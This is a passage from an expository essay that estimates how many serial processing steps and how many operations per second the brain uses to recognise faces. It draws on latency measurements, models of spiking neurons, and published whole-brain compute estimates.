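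Earlier work had suggested that these codes change over time. She, Benna and colleagues (2024) studied how the same regions encode familiar faces in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, which Shi and colleagues cite as showing that familiarity triggers a late change. Recognising a friend may therefore take more processing than telling two strangers apart.

These findings are consistent with Delorme and Thorpe's simulation. A single pass can identify faces in principle, and the early activity in the macaques did contain some information about identity. But the brain continues to process a face after the first signals reach the temporal lobe, even when the face is clear and has no distracting background. An estimate that stops at the first spike therefore covers detection but omits at least one further round of processing.

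### A time budget from eye to temporal lobe

The first signals take about 90 milliseconds to reach a macaque's temporal lobe. Travel takes up part of that time. The rest is taken up by converting light into electrical signals, passing signals across synapses, and integration, the build-up of a neuron's voltage until it fires.

The retina is slow because light acts on its receptors through a chain of chemical reactions, and the signal then passes through several layers of cells before the first spike. The delay depends on brightness and on the type of cell. *Visual response latencies of magnocellular and parvocellular LGN neurons in macaque monkeys* compared two pathways through the LGN, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, using recordings from 158 neurons in two anaesthetised monkeys. The fastest responses in the magnocellular pathway, which is sensitive to faint contrast but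 not to colour, came before the fastest in the parvocellular pathway, which carries colour and fine detail. The gap at the cortex is roughly 20 milliseconds, and it depends on the wiring of the retina as well as on axon speed.

Travel time depends on conduction speed, which is higher in fibres with an insulating sheath of myelin. Physiologists have measured about 3.5 metres per second in the myelinated fibres that link the first two visual areas of the monkey cortex. The bare fibres that run sideways within the cortex are slower again, at a few tenths of a metre per second or less. Short bare fibres can therefore cause as much delay as long insulated ones. A spike takes 10 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres at 10 metres per second, and it takes just as long to cover 3 millimetres at 0.3 metres per second:

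3 mm ÷ 0.3 m/s = 0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.01 seconds, or 10 milliseconds

The following breakdown accounts for the 90 milliseconds that a neuron near the front of the macaque temporal lobe takes to respond. The distances, the retinal delay and the signal speed from the eye to the cortex are assumed round numbers. The route passes through five cortical areas.

| Part of the route | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
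| Light conversion and retinal circuits | 20 to 40 ms, middle value used | 30 ms |
| Travel from the eye to the primary visual cortex | 8 cm at 10 m/s | 8 ms |
| Travel from there to the temporal lobe | 5 cm at 3.5 m/s | 14 ms |
| Travel within the five cortical areas | 0.5 mm in each at 0.3 m/s | 8 ms |
| Synaptic delay and integration | what remains | 30 ms |
| Total | | 90 ms |

Transport takes 30 milliseconds, a third of the total. The retina takes another third, leaving 30 milliseconds for all the synapses and neurons after it. If the fibres to the temporal lobe carried spikes at 10 metres per second, travel along them would take 5 milliseconds instead of 14, leaving 39. At 2 metres per second it would take 25, leaving 19. The retina's delay matters about as much, since a value between 20 and 40 milliseconds would change the remainder by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction.

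Delorme and Thorpe assume that each cortical area has at least two synaptic stages, and that each stage takes about 10 milliseconds for conduction and integration combined. Five areas would then take 100 milliseconds, which is more than the whole latency, even without counting the retina. But the 10 milliseconds is an average, and the first spikes to arrive come from the fastest neurons. Some connections also skip an area, and a neuron can start to respond before the previous area has finished. In the budget above, the relay station and the five cortical areas have 60 milliseconds in total, or 10 each. This is at the bottom of Panzeri's range of 10 to 20 milliseconds and is too short for local feedback, which needs 15.

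The human brain is larger than the monkey's. Doubling the two long distances adds 22 milliseconds and brings the total to about 112, if everything else stays the same. That explains less than half of the gap between the monkey's 90 milliseconds and the 150 to 170 measured in human scalp recordings. The rest might come from slower integration in people, or from the time needed to activate enough neurons to produce a signal at the scalp.

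A reasonable estimate of the time people take to detect a face is 150 milliseconds. Nobody has measured the extra time for identifying one as directly, but adding the 40 to 65 milliseconds that Macé and colleagues found for birds and dogs gives 190 to 215 milliseconds. The delay in the macaques was similar, with the code for faces settling 58 milliseconds after the code for objects. About 200 milliseconds is therefore a fair working figure for identifying a face, which is less than half the time allowed in the 100-step argument.

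## What counts as one step

The depth of a computation is the task time divided by the step time, so it depends on what counts as a step. The table below keeps the task time at 150 milliseconds, the estimated time to detect a face, and changes only the definition of a step.

| Definition of a step | Length | Steps in 150 ms | What happens in that time | Must the next stage wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
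| Simulation time-step | 0.1 ms | 1,500 | A program updates its variables once | No |
| Synaptic delay | 1 ms | 150 | A signal crosses from one neuron to the next | Yes, and usually for longer |
| Recovery time | 5 ms | 30 | A neuron that has fired becomes ready to fire again | Only if the same neuron has to fire twice |
| Processing stage | 10 ms | 15 | The first response spreads from one group of neurons to the next | Yes, for the first spikes |
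| Membrane integration | 20 ms | 7 or 8 | A neuron's voltage moves most of the way to a new level | Only until the voltage reaches the threshold |
| Interval between spikes at 10 Hz | 100 ms | 1 or 2 | The same neuron fires again | No |

The results differ by a factor of a thousand, although each duration is reasonable for the process it describes. A duration can be used to count serial steps only if the next stage can't start until that time has passed.

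### What each length measures

The time-step is a feature of the software. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, which contains about 100,000 neurons. Programs that run the model at fixed intervals update it at least every 0.1 milliseconds. Ten seconds of simulated time contain 100,000 such intervals and about 2.47 million spikes, so on average only about 25 of the 100,000 neurons fire in each interval.

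A signal in a simulation may also need many time-steps to get from one neuron to the next. *Learning sequence timing and control of replay speed* (2026) uses time-steps of 0.1 milliseconds but a delay of 2 milliseconds between excitatory neurons. A spike therefore takes 20 time-steps to affect the next excitatory neuron, and a signal could cross at most 75 such connections in a row in 150 milliseconds. daCunha, Pena and Turqueti (2026), in *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping*, propose using timed events instead of fixed time-steps, so that the description does not depend on the size of the time-step.

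The synaptic delay is the minimum time a signal takes to cross a synapse, and one millisecond is a high estimate of it. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* gives 150 to 500 microseconds at body temperature, which would allow 300 to 1,000 steps in 150 milliseconds. But the chain continues only if the receiving neuron also fires. In the same paper, the time from a spike in one neuron to a spike in the next averaged 1.4 milliseconds at 36 °C, including travel, the synaptic delay and integration. At that speed, just over 100 steps would fit in the same period.

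Most links are probably slower, because a neuron usually needs many inputs before it fires. Wolfgang Maass (2001) notes in *On the relevance of time in neural computation and learning* that a resting neuron is about 20 millivolts below its threshold, while one incoming spike changes its voltage by a few millivolts at most.

Recovery time matters much less. After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for a short time, and for a few milliseconds after that it needs a stronger input than usual. The next neuron in the chain doesn't have to wait for this recovery. Hawkins and Blakeslee included recovery in their 5 milliseconds per neuron, but it can slow a chain only if the chain returns to a neuron that has already fired.

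The figure of 10 milliseconds per processing stage comes from neurons' response times. Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen (2001), in *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing*, note that some neurons in the monkey brain respond to faces and other complex images after 100 to 150 milliseconds. The signal crosses roughly ten layers of neurons to reach them, which leaves little more than 10 milliseconds per layer. This includes the signal's travel time, synaptic delay and the time each neuron takes to reach its threshold.

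Using this figure to count stages is partly circular. Dividing 150 milliseconds by 10 gives 15 stages, but Thorpe and colleagues got the 10 milliseconds by assuming there were ten stages. Simulations provide a separate check. Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues (2001), in *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, found that information could pass through a simulated network in 6 to 7 milliseconds per layer when signals only went forwards and there was little noise. At that speed, 150 milliseconds would allow 21 to 25 stages.

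In the same simulation, the excitatory neurons had a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, about three times as long as a signal took to pass through a layer. The time constant, τ, is the time a neuron's voltage takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a new level after its input changes. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches the threshold, which can happen much sooner. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by D millivolts, and the threshold is d millivolts away, then

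time to threshold = −τ × ln(1 − d/D)

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and the input would eventually raise the voltage by 40 millivolts. A neuron 20 millivolts below its threshold fires after 14 milliseconds. If background activity has brought it to within 5 millivolts of the threshold, it fires in less than 3 milliseconds.

### Why the interval between spikes is a poor step length

A signal can cross about ten layers of neurons in 150 milliseconds. A neuron that fires at 10 Hz spikes every 100 milliseconds on average, and using this interval as the step length would give a depth of only one or two in the same time. That estimate is too low because it wrongly assumes that each stage must wait for a second spike from the same neuron.

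In any 10-millisecond window, only about a tenth of the neurons that fire at 10 Hz send a spike. Which neurons fire and which stay silent can still carry information about the picture.

*First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* (Resulaj, Ruediger and colleagues, 2018) tested how much activity the next stages need. The researchers trained mice to run on a treadmill that moved a striped patch across a screen. The mice received water for stopping the patch in the middle if its stripes were at one angle, but not if they were 45 degrees away from it. The researchers could silence the primary visual cortex within about 8 milliseconds by activating its inhibitory neurons with light.

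When they silenced it 44 milliseconds after it had begun to respond, the mice chose correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 80 milliseconds of activity, accuracy rose to 76%, and with 300 milliseconds it reached 92%. During the first 80 milliseconds, neurons that responded differently to the two patterns fired one spike or none on 80% of trials, even for the pattern that made them fire more. Their median response was 0.6 spikes, a rate of 7.5 Hz, or one spike every 133 milliseconds.

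The mice could therefore make most of their choices correctly from activity lasting less than the average interval between spikes. Later spikes still helped, and cutting off activity at 80 milliseconds reduced accuracy more when the two angles differed by only 15 degrees than it had in the easier task. Telling two faces apart may likewise need more spikes than detecting a face.

### Rank-order coding

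Delorme and Thorpe trained a simulated network to identify faces using the order in which its neurons fired, a scheme called rank-order coding. A neuron with a strong input reaches its threshold sooner than one with a weak input, so the firing order can show which inputs were strongest.

In the scheme that Thorpe and colleagues describe, each incoming spike also triggers inhibition that makes the receiving neuron less sensitive to later spikes. Suppose neurons A, B and C send signals to a fourth neuron through synapses with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the fourth neuron's sensitivity halves after each spike. The first spike then counts in full, the second for half and the third for a quarter.

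| Order of firing | Calculation | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 + 2 × ½ + 1 × ¼ | 4.25 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ | 4.00 |
| B, A, C | 2 + 3 × ½ + 1 × ¼ | 3.75 |
| B, C, A | 2 + 1 × ½ + 3 × ¼ | 3.25 |
| C, A, B | 1 + 3 × ½ + 2 × ¼ | 3.00 |
| C, B, A | 1 + 2 × ½ + 3 × ¼ | 2.75 |

If the receiving neuron has a threshold of 4.1, it fires only when A, B and C fire in that order. With a threshold of 4, it fires as soon as A and B have fired in that order, even if C has not. A stage can therefore begin to respond before all the neurons in the previous one have fired.

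The advantage of using firing order grows with the number of neurons. Three neurons can fire in six different orders if they all fire, fewer than the eight possible combinations of firing and silence. Ten neurons can fire in about 3.6 million orders but have only 1,024 such combinations.

Thorpe and colleagues also argued that firing rates are too slow a code. If a neuron fires at random moments and produces one spike in 10 milliseconds, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 474 Hz. Averaging over neurons with the same rate narrows the range, but measuring 100 Hz to within 10 Hz would take 281 of them. The optic nerve doesn't have enough fibres for that many per point in the image. In *Rate Coding Versus Temporal Order Coding*, Van Rullen and Thorpe compared rate codes with codes based on the order of firing in a model of the retina, and found that rate codes were far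 from optimal for fast transmission. When they rebuilt pictures from the order of firing, many objects were recognisable after only 1 to 2% of the model's cells had fired.

These results show that rank-order coding would be efficient, but not that the brain uses it. Rolls's recordings suggest that the temporal lobe does not. In the mice, the first spike came 12 milliseconds earlier on average for a neuron's preferred pattern, but the timing varied a lot from trial to trial. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019) found that single neurons in the mouse visual cortex were unreliable when a pattern was barely visible, and that combining many neurons quickly improved the result. Neurons can be combined without using the order in which they fire.

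Rank-order coding also works best when the picture appears suddenly, because all the neurons then start at the same moment. *Oscillations and Rank-Order Coding* (Thorpe, Vanrullen and colleagues, 2001) acknowledged that the stimulus itself can produce misleading differences in order. However, the choice of code makes little difference to the depth, because a stage can pass on information without any neuron firing twice, whether the code uses the order of spikes or a rate averaged over many neurons.

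### The assumption of a shared clock

Most artificial neural networks compute in rounds, one layer at a time, so their steps can be counted exactly. Neurons in the brain may not work in rounds, in which case their computation has no exact number of steps.

Maass gives two conditions, either of which would justify treating real neurons like the units of such a network. The first is that a clock in the brain divides its activity into steps. At each step a neuron either fires or does not, depending only on which neurons fired in the previous step, and the exact moment of firing within a step makes no difference. The second is that the timing of individual spikes carries no information, so only the number of spikes a neuron fires in a given period matters.

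Some nervous systems may meet the first condition. When a locust smells something, the smell-processing part of its brain produces a regular oscillation, which might act as a clock. The same neuron can meet the second condition in one task and fail it in another. Maass describes a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly whose firing rate carries the information when a pattern moves at a constant speed. When the speed varies, the timing of each spike carries several bits of information.

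Maass argued that fast vision does not meet the second condition because each neuron has time for only one or two spikes, the same reason Delorme and Thorpe gave. This counts against rates measured from single neurons but not against rates averaged over a large group.

Dividing 150 milliseconds by 10 milliseconds per stage gives about 15 stages that the first signals pass through. The brain has no clock to synchronize its neurons, so these stages are not rounds of computation in which every neuron takes part once.

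One step by a spiking neuron is also not always equivalent to one step by an artificial unit. Maass gives the example of detecting whether any two of n input spikes coincide, when the spikes otherwise arrive well apart. A single spiking neuron can do this, because two simultaneous inputs can push it over a threshold that neither would reach alone. A standard network of units with smooth responses needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 intermediate units, or 497 for 1,000 inputs.

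Maass also proved that a network of spiking neurons with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. With realistic neurons, this would take about 20 milliseconds. We therefore can't infer how complicated a function the brain is computing from a short processing time alone. However, the theorem does not limit how many neurons the layer needs, so it doesn't show that a brain could recognise faces this way.

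### Feedback in continuous time

If we count computation in rounds of firing, feedback looks too slow for rapid vision. Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire, and B's signal back makes A fire again. If each neuron waits its usual interval between spikes, which is 100 milliseconds at 10 Hz, one cycle takes 200 milliseconds, longer than the whole task. A network that needed several cycles to settle would take even longer.

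In *Time for retrieval in recurrent associative memories*, Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) found three mistakes in this reasoning. First, it assumes that connections within an area can change its response only after a signal has travelled around a loop. Background activity keeps some neurons close to their threshold, so a spike from A may make one of them fire almost at once, whether or not anything returns to A. Second, it gives too much importance to a single pair of neurons, when each neuron receives thousands of inputs. Third, it assumes that neurons take turns, although they fire at different moments in continuous time unless a special mechanism synchronises them.

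They therefore defined an area's response as dependent on recurrent processing if removing the connections between the neurons in that area would change the response. This definition doesn't require a complete loop, so feedback connections can contribute within 20 milliseconds, even though most complete loops take longer.

In their mathematical analysis, the speed depends mainly on how long the effect of an excitatory synapse lasts, which can be as little as 5 to 10 milliseconds, and hardly at all on how often the neurons fire. They compared this to a wave in a solid, which travels at a different speed from the particles that carry it.

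The analysis is exact only when the network is already close to its final state. The simulation, with 8,192 excitatory and 500 inhibitory neurons, was slower. Given a fifth of a stored pattern, it recovered part of the rest in about 50 to 100 milliseconds, but it could not hold the complete pattern stably.

Panzeri and colleagues later obtained faster results, which are the source of the figure of 15 milliseconds per area for local feedback. They simulated four layers, each with 800 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons, with trained feedback connections inside the layers. When they added noise to the connections between layers, the network retrieved more information with feedback than without it, and the benefit appeared after 17 to 18 milliseconds per layer. At 15 milliseconds per stage, a 150-millisecond task has time for ten stages, each with some feedback.

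Their program itself used time-steps of 1 millisecond, or 0.1 milliseconds for the dendrites. A model can therefore show the effects of continuous time if its time-steps are much shorter than the processes it simulates. The earlier models that made feedback look slow used one time-step for each complete feedback cycle.

### Hard cases

A single neuron may carry out more than one step. Maass describes "hot spots" on dendrites, where several synapses lie close together near a concentration of voltage-sensitive channels. If enough of these synapses receive spikes at nearly the same time, the branch can produce its own electrical pulse, which helps determine whether the neuron fires. The branch and the cell body each combine inputs and compare the result with a threshold, and the cell body's comparison depends on the branch's.

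Counting neurons gives one step here, but counting threshold operations gives two. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* separates the synaptic delay, less than half a millisecond, from the time the signal takes to travel along the dendrite and trigger a spike. Both delays are already part of the 10 milliseconds per stage. If every stage included one such operation in the dendrites, 15 stages would contain 30 serial operations in the same 150 milliseconds. (Modelling dendrites may also add to the total number of operations, but that is a separate question.)

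A loop within one area causes a similar problem. If a signal passes from neuron A to neuron B and back to A, counting areas gives one step, while counting spikes gives three. The recovery time does matter here, because A has to fire twice. Treves and colleagues put the period in which a neuron cannot fire at all at 1 to 2 milliseconds, so a loop between two neurons could be very fast if both were ready to fire.

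Delorme and Thorpe consider a network functionally feedforward as long as no neuron has to fire more than once, even if its wiring contains loops. They would even count signals that return to an earlier area as feedforward, if these arrive before some of its neurons have fired. This rule is sensible for the first wave of activity, but it leaves out later changes, such as the switch between two codes that Shi and colleagues found in the macaque face patch. If the second code depends on the first, as in their simulated network, the switch should count as another step, even though the signal has not moved to a new area.

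Areas can also be active at the same time. In *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex*, Eickhoff, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026) combined brain scans with magnetic recordings from five people who looked at simple shapes to estimate when each area contributed to the magnetic signal. The middle half of the primary visual cortex's contribution fell between 89 and 199 milliseconds after a shape appeared, and that of later visual areas fell between 151 and 258 milliseconds.

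The two periods overlap by 48 milliseconds, and the researchers reject the interpretation that one area simply follows the other. Depth depends on the delay before the next area can start, not on how long the first one stays active. Using the 110 milliseconds of activity in the primary visual cortex as a step would therefore understate the depth, giving a figure between one and two. A car factory may likewise take an hour to build each car and still finish one every minute, because different stations work on different cars at once.

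Recordings from single neurons show even more overlap. *Neural Selectivity for Visual Motion in Macaque Area V3A* reports that response latencies within one visual area ranged from 40 to 243 milliseconds, with a median of 78. This range is about 20 times the average delay between stages. According to *Combining Structural Connectivity and Response Latencies*, neurons in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, can respond as early as some in the primary visual cortex. An area's place in the anatomical hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to when its neurons respond. A signal's path could have fewer stages than a diagram of the areas suggests, or more if it includes loops.

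### Choosing a definition

The shortest typical delay from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's is the best choice for setting an upper limit on how many neurons can fire one after another. A delay of 1.4 milliseconds allows just over 100 steps in 150 milliseconds. This is close to Feldman's 100 steps by coincidence, since he started from half a second and a few milliseconds per neuron.

The time per processing stage is more suitable for a comparison with the layers of an artificial network, because in each stage many neurons combine their inputs and pass on a result. At 10 to 15 milliseconds per stage, the estimate is 10 to 15 stages. Computation in dendrites or fast local loops could make the true depth several times greater, so this estimate should not serve as an upper limit.

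The other lengths measure different things. A simulation's time-step determines how often the program updates its variables, and recovery time limits how soon a neuron can fire again. The membrane time constant indicates how long an input keeps affecting a neuron's voltage. The interval between spikes helps estimate how many synaptic events occur during the task but should not be used to calculate depth.

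## What counts as one operation

Estimating the total number of operations requires deciding how many operations each synaptic event counts as. Most published estimates cover the whole brain for one second instead of a single task, and they range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second. Much of the disagreement comes from the firing rates the estimators assumed and what they chose to count.

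### Carlsmith's whole-brain estimate

Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a neuron matters to a task only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The estimate multiplies three ranges:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

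The range covers a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, would be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are Carlsmith's personal judgements, reached after consulting more than 30 experts.

The low value of one FLOP per event comes from counting a synapse's effect as a single addition. When a spike arrives, a program adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A connection in an artificial network also needs a multiplication because its input can take any value, whereas a spike either arrives or doesn't.

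Some models might need even less than one FLOP per spike. An artificial unit's output corresponds loosely to a firing rate, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If a neuron fires five times in the period that one output covers, the artificial network uses 2 FLOP for the connection, compared with 5 at one FLOP per spike.

These additions don't need much precision either. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, because a synapse has a limited number of distinguishable strengths. One study Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, or about 26 different strengths. Another suggested that some synapses may have only two strengths.

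The high value of 100 FLOP accounts for effects that a single addition leaves out. Channels in the receiving neuron's membrane open and close over several milliseconds after a spike, so the voltage rises and fades gradually. This can affect when the neuron fires, because two inputs reinforce each other only if their effects overlap. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this change over time, at least 1 for applying the weight and at least 10 for learning, or about 50 in all. Carlsmith chose 100 to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave a margin for anything missing, such as more complicated uses of the randomness in chemical release. He counted learning separately. Carlsmith acknowledges that the low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

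An estimate for a single act of recognition can leave out most of the computation involved in learning, because people identify a face in about 200 milliseconds and many of the changes involved in learning take minutes or days. Without learning, Sarpeshkar's budget falls to about 41 FLOP per spike. However, some synapses change strength within a few hundred milliseconds, so learning may still add some computation.

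The same reasoning applies to many of the brain's slower signals. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides. Such signals can influence how a person sees a face, for instance by making the person more alert, but they change too slowly to add much computation during the task.

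### How often neurons fire

A whole-brain estimate needs the average firing rate over all neurons, including those that rarely fire. Carlsmith reports that neurons in living brains usually fire at between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Older estimates often assumed higher rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 Hz in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 200 Hz in 1999. Certain cells in slices of human cortex can sustain more than 300 Hz, and the face-selective neurons that Rolls recorded in monkeys often reached 100 Hz, but these are peak rates in particular cells.

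The strongest evidence for a low average firing rate comes from the brain's energy supply. During a spike, sodium flows into the neuron and potassium flows out, and the neuron uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie compared the energy a spike uses with the energy available and calculated that neurons in the human cortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 Hz, or one spike every six seconds. When Lennie chose values that all underestimated the energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 Hz would use more than the whole body.

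A rough calculation supports these limits. In Lennie's energy budget, spiking uses energy in two ways, each taking about 13% of the neocortex's energy, for a total of 26% at 0.16 Hz. At 1.8 Hz, spikes would use 11 times as much, or 2.9 times all the energy the neocortex normally uses. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so this is about 1.3 times the supply for the whole brain. At 100 Hz, spikes would need about 70 times the brain's supply, or 1,400 watts for a 20-watt brain.

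Recordings tend to give higher average firing rates because an electrode outside a cell can detect it only when it fires, so experimenters mostly record from active cells. If one neuron near an electrode fires at 10 Hz and nine others fire at 0.1 Hz, an experimenter who notices only the first will record an average of 10 Hz, although the true average is 1.09 Hz. This bias could be large, since by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

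AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence; its best guess for the average firing rate is 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the energy calculations and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. If the true average were 10 Hz, the top of Carlsmith's compute range would rise from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but Lennie's calculation would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

However, the energy supply limits only the average firing rate over many neurons and a long period, so it allows a small group of neurons to fire at 100 Hz for a fifth of a second. Lennie's figure is therefore a better estimate of the brain's total activity than of the activity of the neurons that respond to a face.

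### Earlier estimates and their inputs

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. Bostrom, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar used the same method with different inputs.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Cost of each spike at a synapse | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
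| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 calculations | about 10¹⁹ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Similar totals can come from very different assumptions. Sarpeshkar's result is only three times Kurzweil's from 1999, but Sarpeshkar assumed a firing rate 40 times lower and 50 times as many operations per spike. If all five earlier estimates had assumed one spike per second and one operation per spike, they would fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second.

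Kurzweil's 2005 estimate used a "reset time" of 5 milliseconds, which allows 200 spikes per second. That is a maximum, because a neuron that is ready to fire may not do so for several seconds. Kurzweil also allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites, and presented the result as an upper limit.

The units also differ. Bostrom counted the bits in each signal, but a bit is a unit of information, not an arithmetic operation. Adding two 32-bit numbers, for example, uses 64 bits of input but counts as one FLOP. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ therefore cannot be compared directly with Sarpeshkar's 6 × 10¹⁶, although the two numbers are close.

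Similar totals can also result from errors that cancel. In a Princeton blog post, the computer scientist Adams (2013), in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, made this calculation:

10⁹ neurons × 1,000 inputs each × 100 Hz × 10 FLOP = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The human brain has about 86 times as many neurons as the calculation uses, while the firing rate of 100 Hz is at least 100 times too high if Carlsmith's range for it is right. With 86 billion neurons firing at 1 Hz, and the other inputs unchanged, the result is 8.6 × 10¹⁴, almost the same as before. At 0.1 Hz it would be a tenth as large. Adams warned readers not to take the calculation too seriously, but someone who saw only the total might think it independently confirmed the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain's total computation.

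### Counting events or time-steps

All these estimates charge for a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is event counting. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With time-steps of 1 millisecond, each synapse needs 1,000 updates per second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 time-steps per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

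Event counting gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the same synapses, with the same number of operations per update. The ratio of the time-step total to the event total is the number of time-steps per second divided by the firing rate. With 1-millisecond time-steps, the time-step total is 1,000 times higher at a firing rate of 1 Hz and 10,000 times higher at 0.1 Hz. Shortening the time-steps to 0.1 milliseconds would raise it another tenfold without any change in what the brain does.

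Carlsmith uses event counting because, in a simple model, nothing happens at a synapse between spikes. If a synapse is updated 1,000 times a second and receives one spike in that second, 999 of the updates add zero. Computers often perform these additions anyway, because skipping them can be awkward on hardware designed for regular blocks of arithmetic. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain's task.

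Some effects of a spike do continue after it arrives, but a program doesn't necessarily have to keep updating them. Suppose the current at a synapse fades exponentially with a time constant τ. If the program needs its value after a time t, it can calculate this directly:

current = starting current × e^(−t/τ)

One calculation can therefore replace many small updates. This doesn't work for every process, especially if several changing quantities affect each other in complicated ways.

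Electrical synapses are harder to treat as events because they let current flow directly between cells, so their effect changes continuously. One expert told Carlsmith that a model could update them at every time-step. If chemical synapses receive one spike per second and the time-step is 1 millisecond, electrical synapses would take as much computation in total as chemical synapses even if there were 1,000 times fewer of them. They are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses, but Carlsmith doesn't give a count that would show whether they are rare enough to take less computation.

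A simulation can also combine the two methods. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described a cortical simulator that updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Even so, they estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave a figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith notes that this figure doesn't match the method they used elsewhere, which would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 time-steps per second).

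### The cost of the neuron itself

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Modeling this step can take as many operations as modeling all the neuron's synapses, even though the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A model may have to update the neuron's voltage every millisecond, while each synapse receives a spike only once a second or less. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets one spike per millisecond on average, so the model updates the voltage about as often as it processes a spike. If each update takes many operations, the updates can take far more operations than the synapses.

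Carlsmith's figures for different models of a neuron span a factor of 100 billion.

| Model of a neuron | Cost of an update | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 18 million FLOP every 1 ms | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10²¹ |
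| Detailed model that this network imitates | perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP per ms | perhaps 10¹³ | perhaps 10²⁴ |

The threshold unit, the kind found in artificial networks, compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs any excess.

The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich's model describes a neuron with two equations:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the neuron's voltage, I is its input, and u is a recovery variable that makes the neuron harder to excite after it has been active. The constants a and b determine the type of neuron. With time-steps of 1 millisecond, updating v takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions. Updating u takes two multiplications and two additions or subtractions. Checking whether v has reached its peak takes one more operation, for a total of 13 per time-step.

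The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how channels for different ions open and close as the voltage changes. It takes about 90 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model, partly because it needs smaller time-steps. Izhikevich argues that his model can still reproduce the same kinds of firing, including firing that slows down during a steady input. The simplest models, which only add up inputs and fire at a threshold, can't do this.

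Carlsmith takes Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. Tests of simple models give this view some support. In one, a two-equation model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed simulated neuron to within 2 milliseconds. But experimenters often test such models by injecting current straight into the cell body, which skips any processing in the dendrites. When researchers injected current into a dendrite of a real neuron as well as its cell body, a two-compartment model matched only about 50% of the spikes, or 72% after they allowed for the neuron's own variability.

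### How much dendrites add

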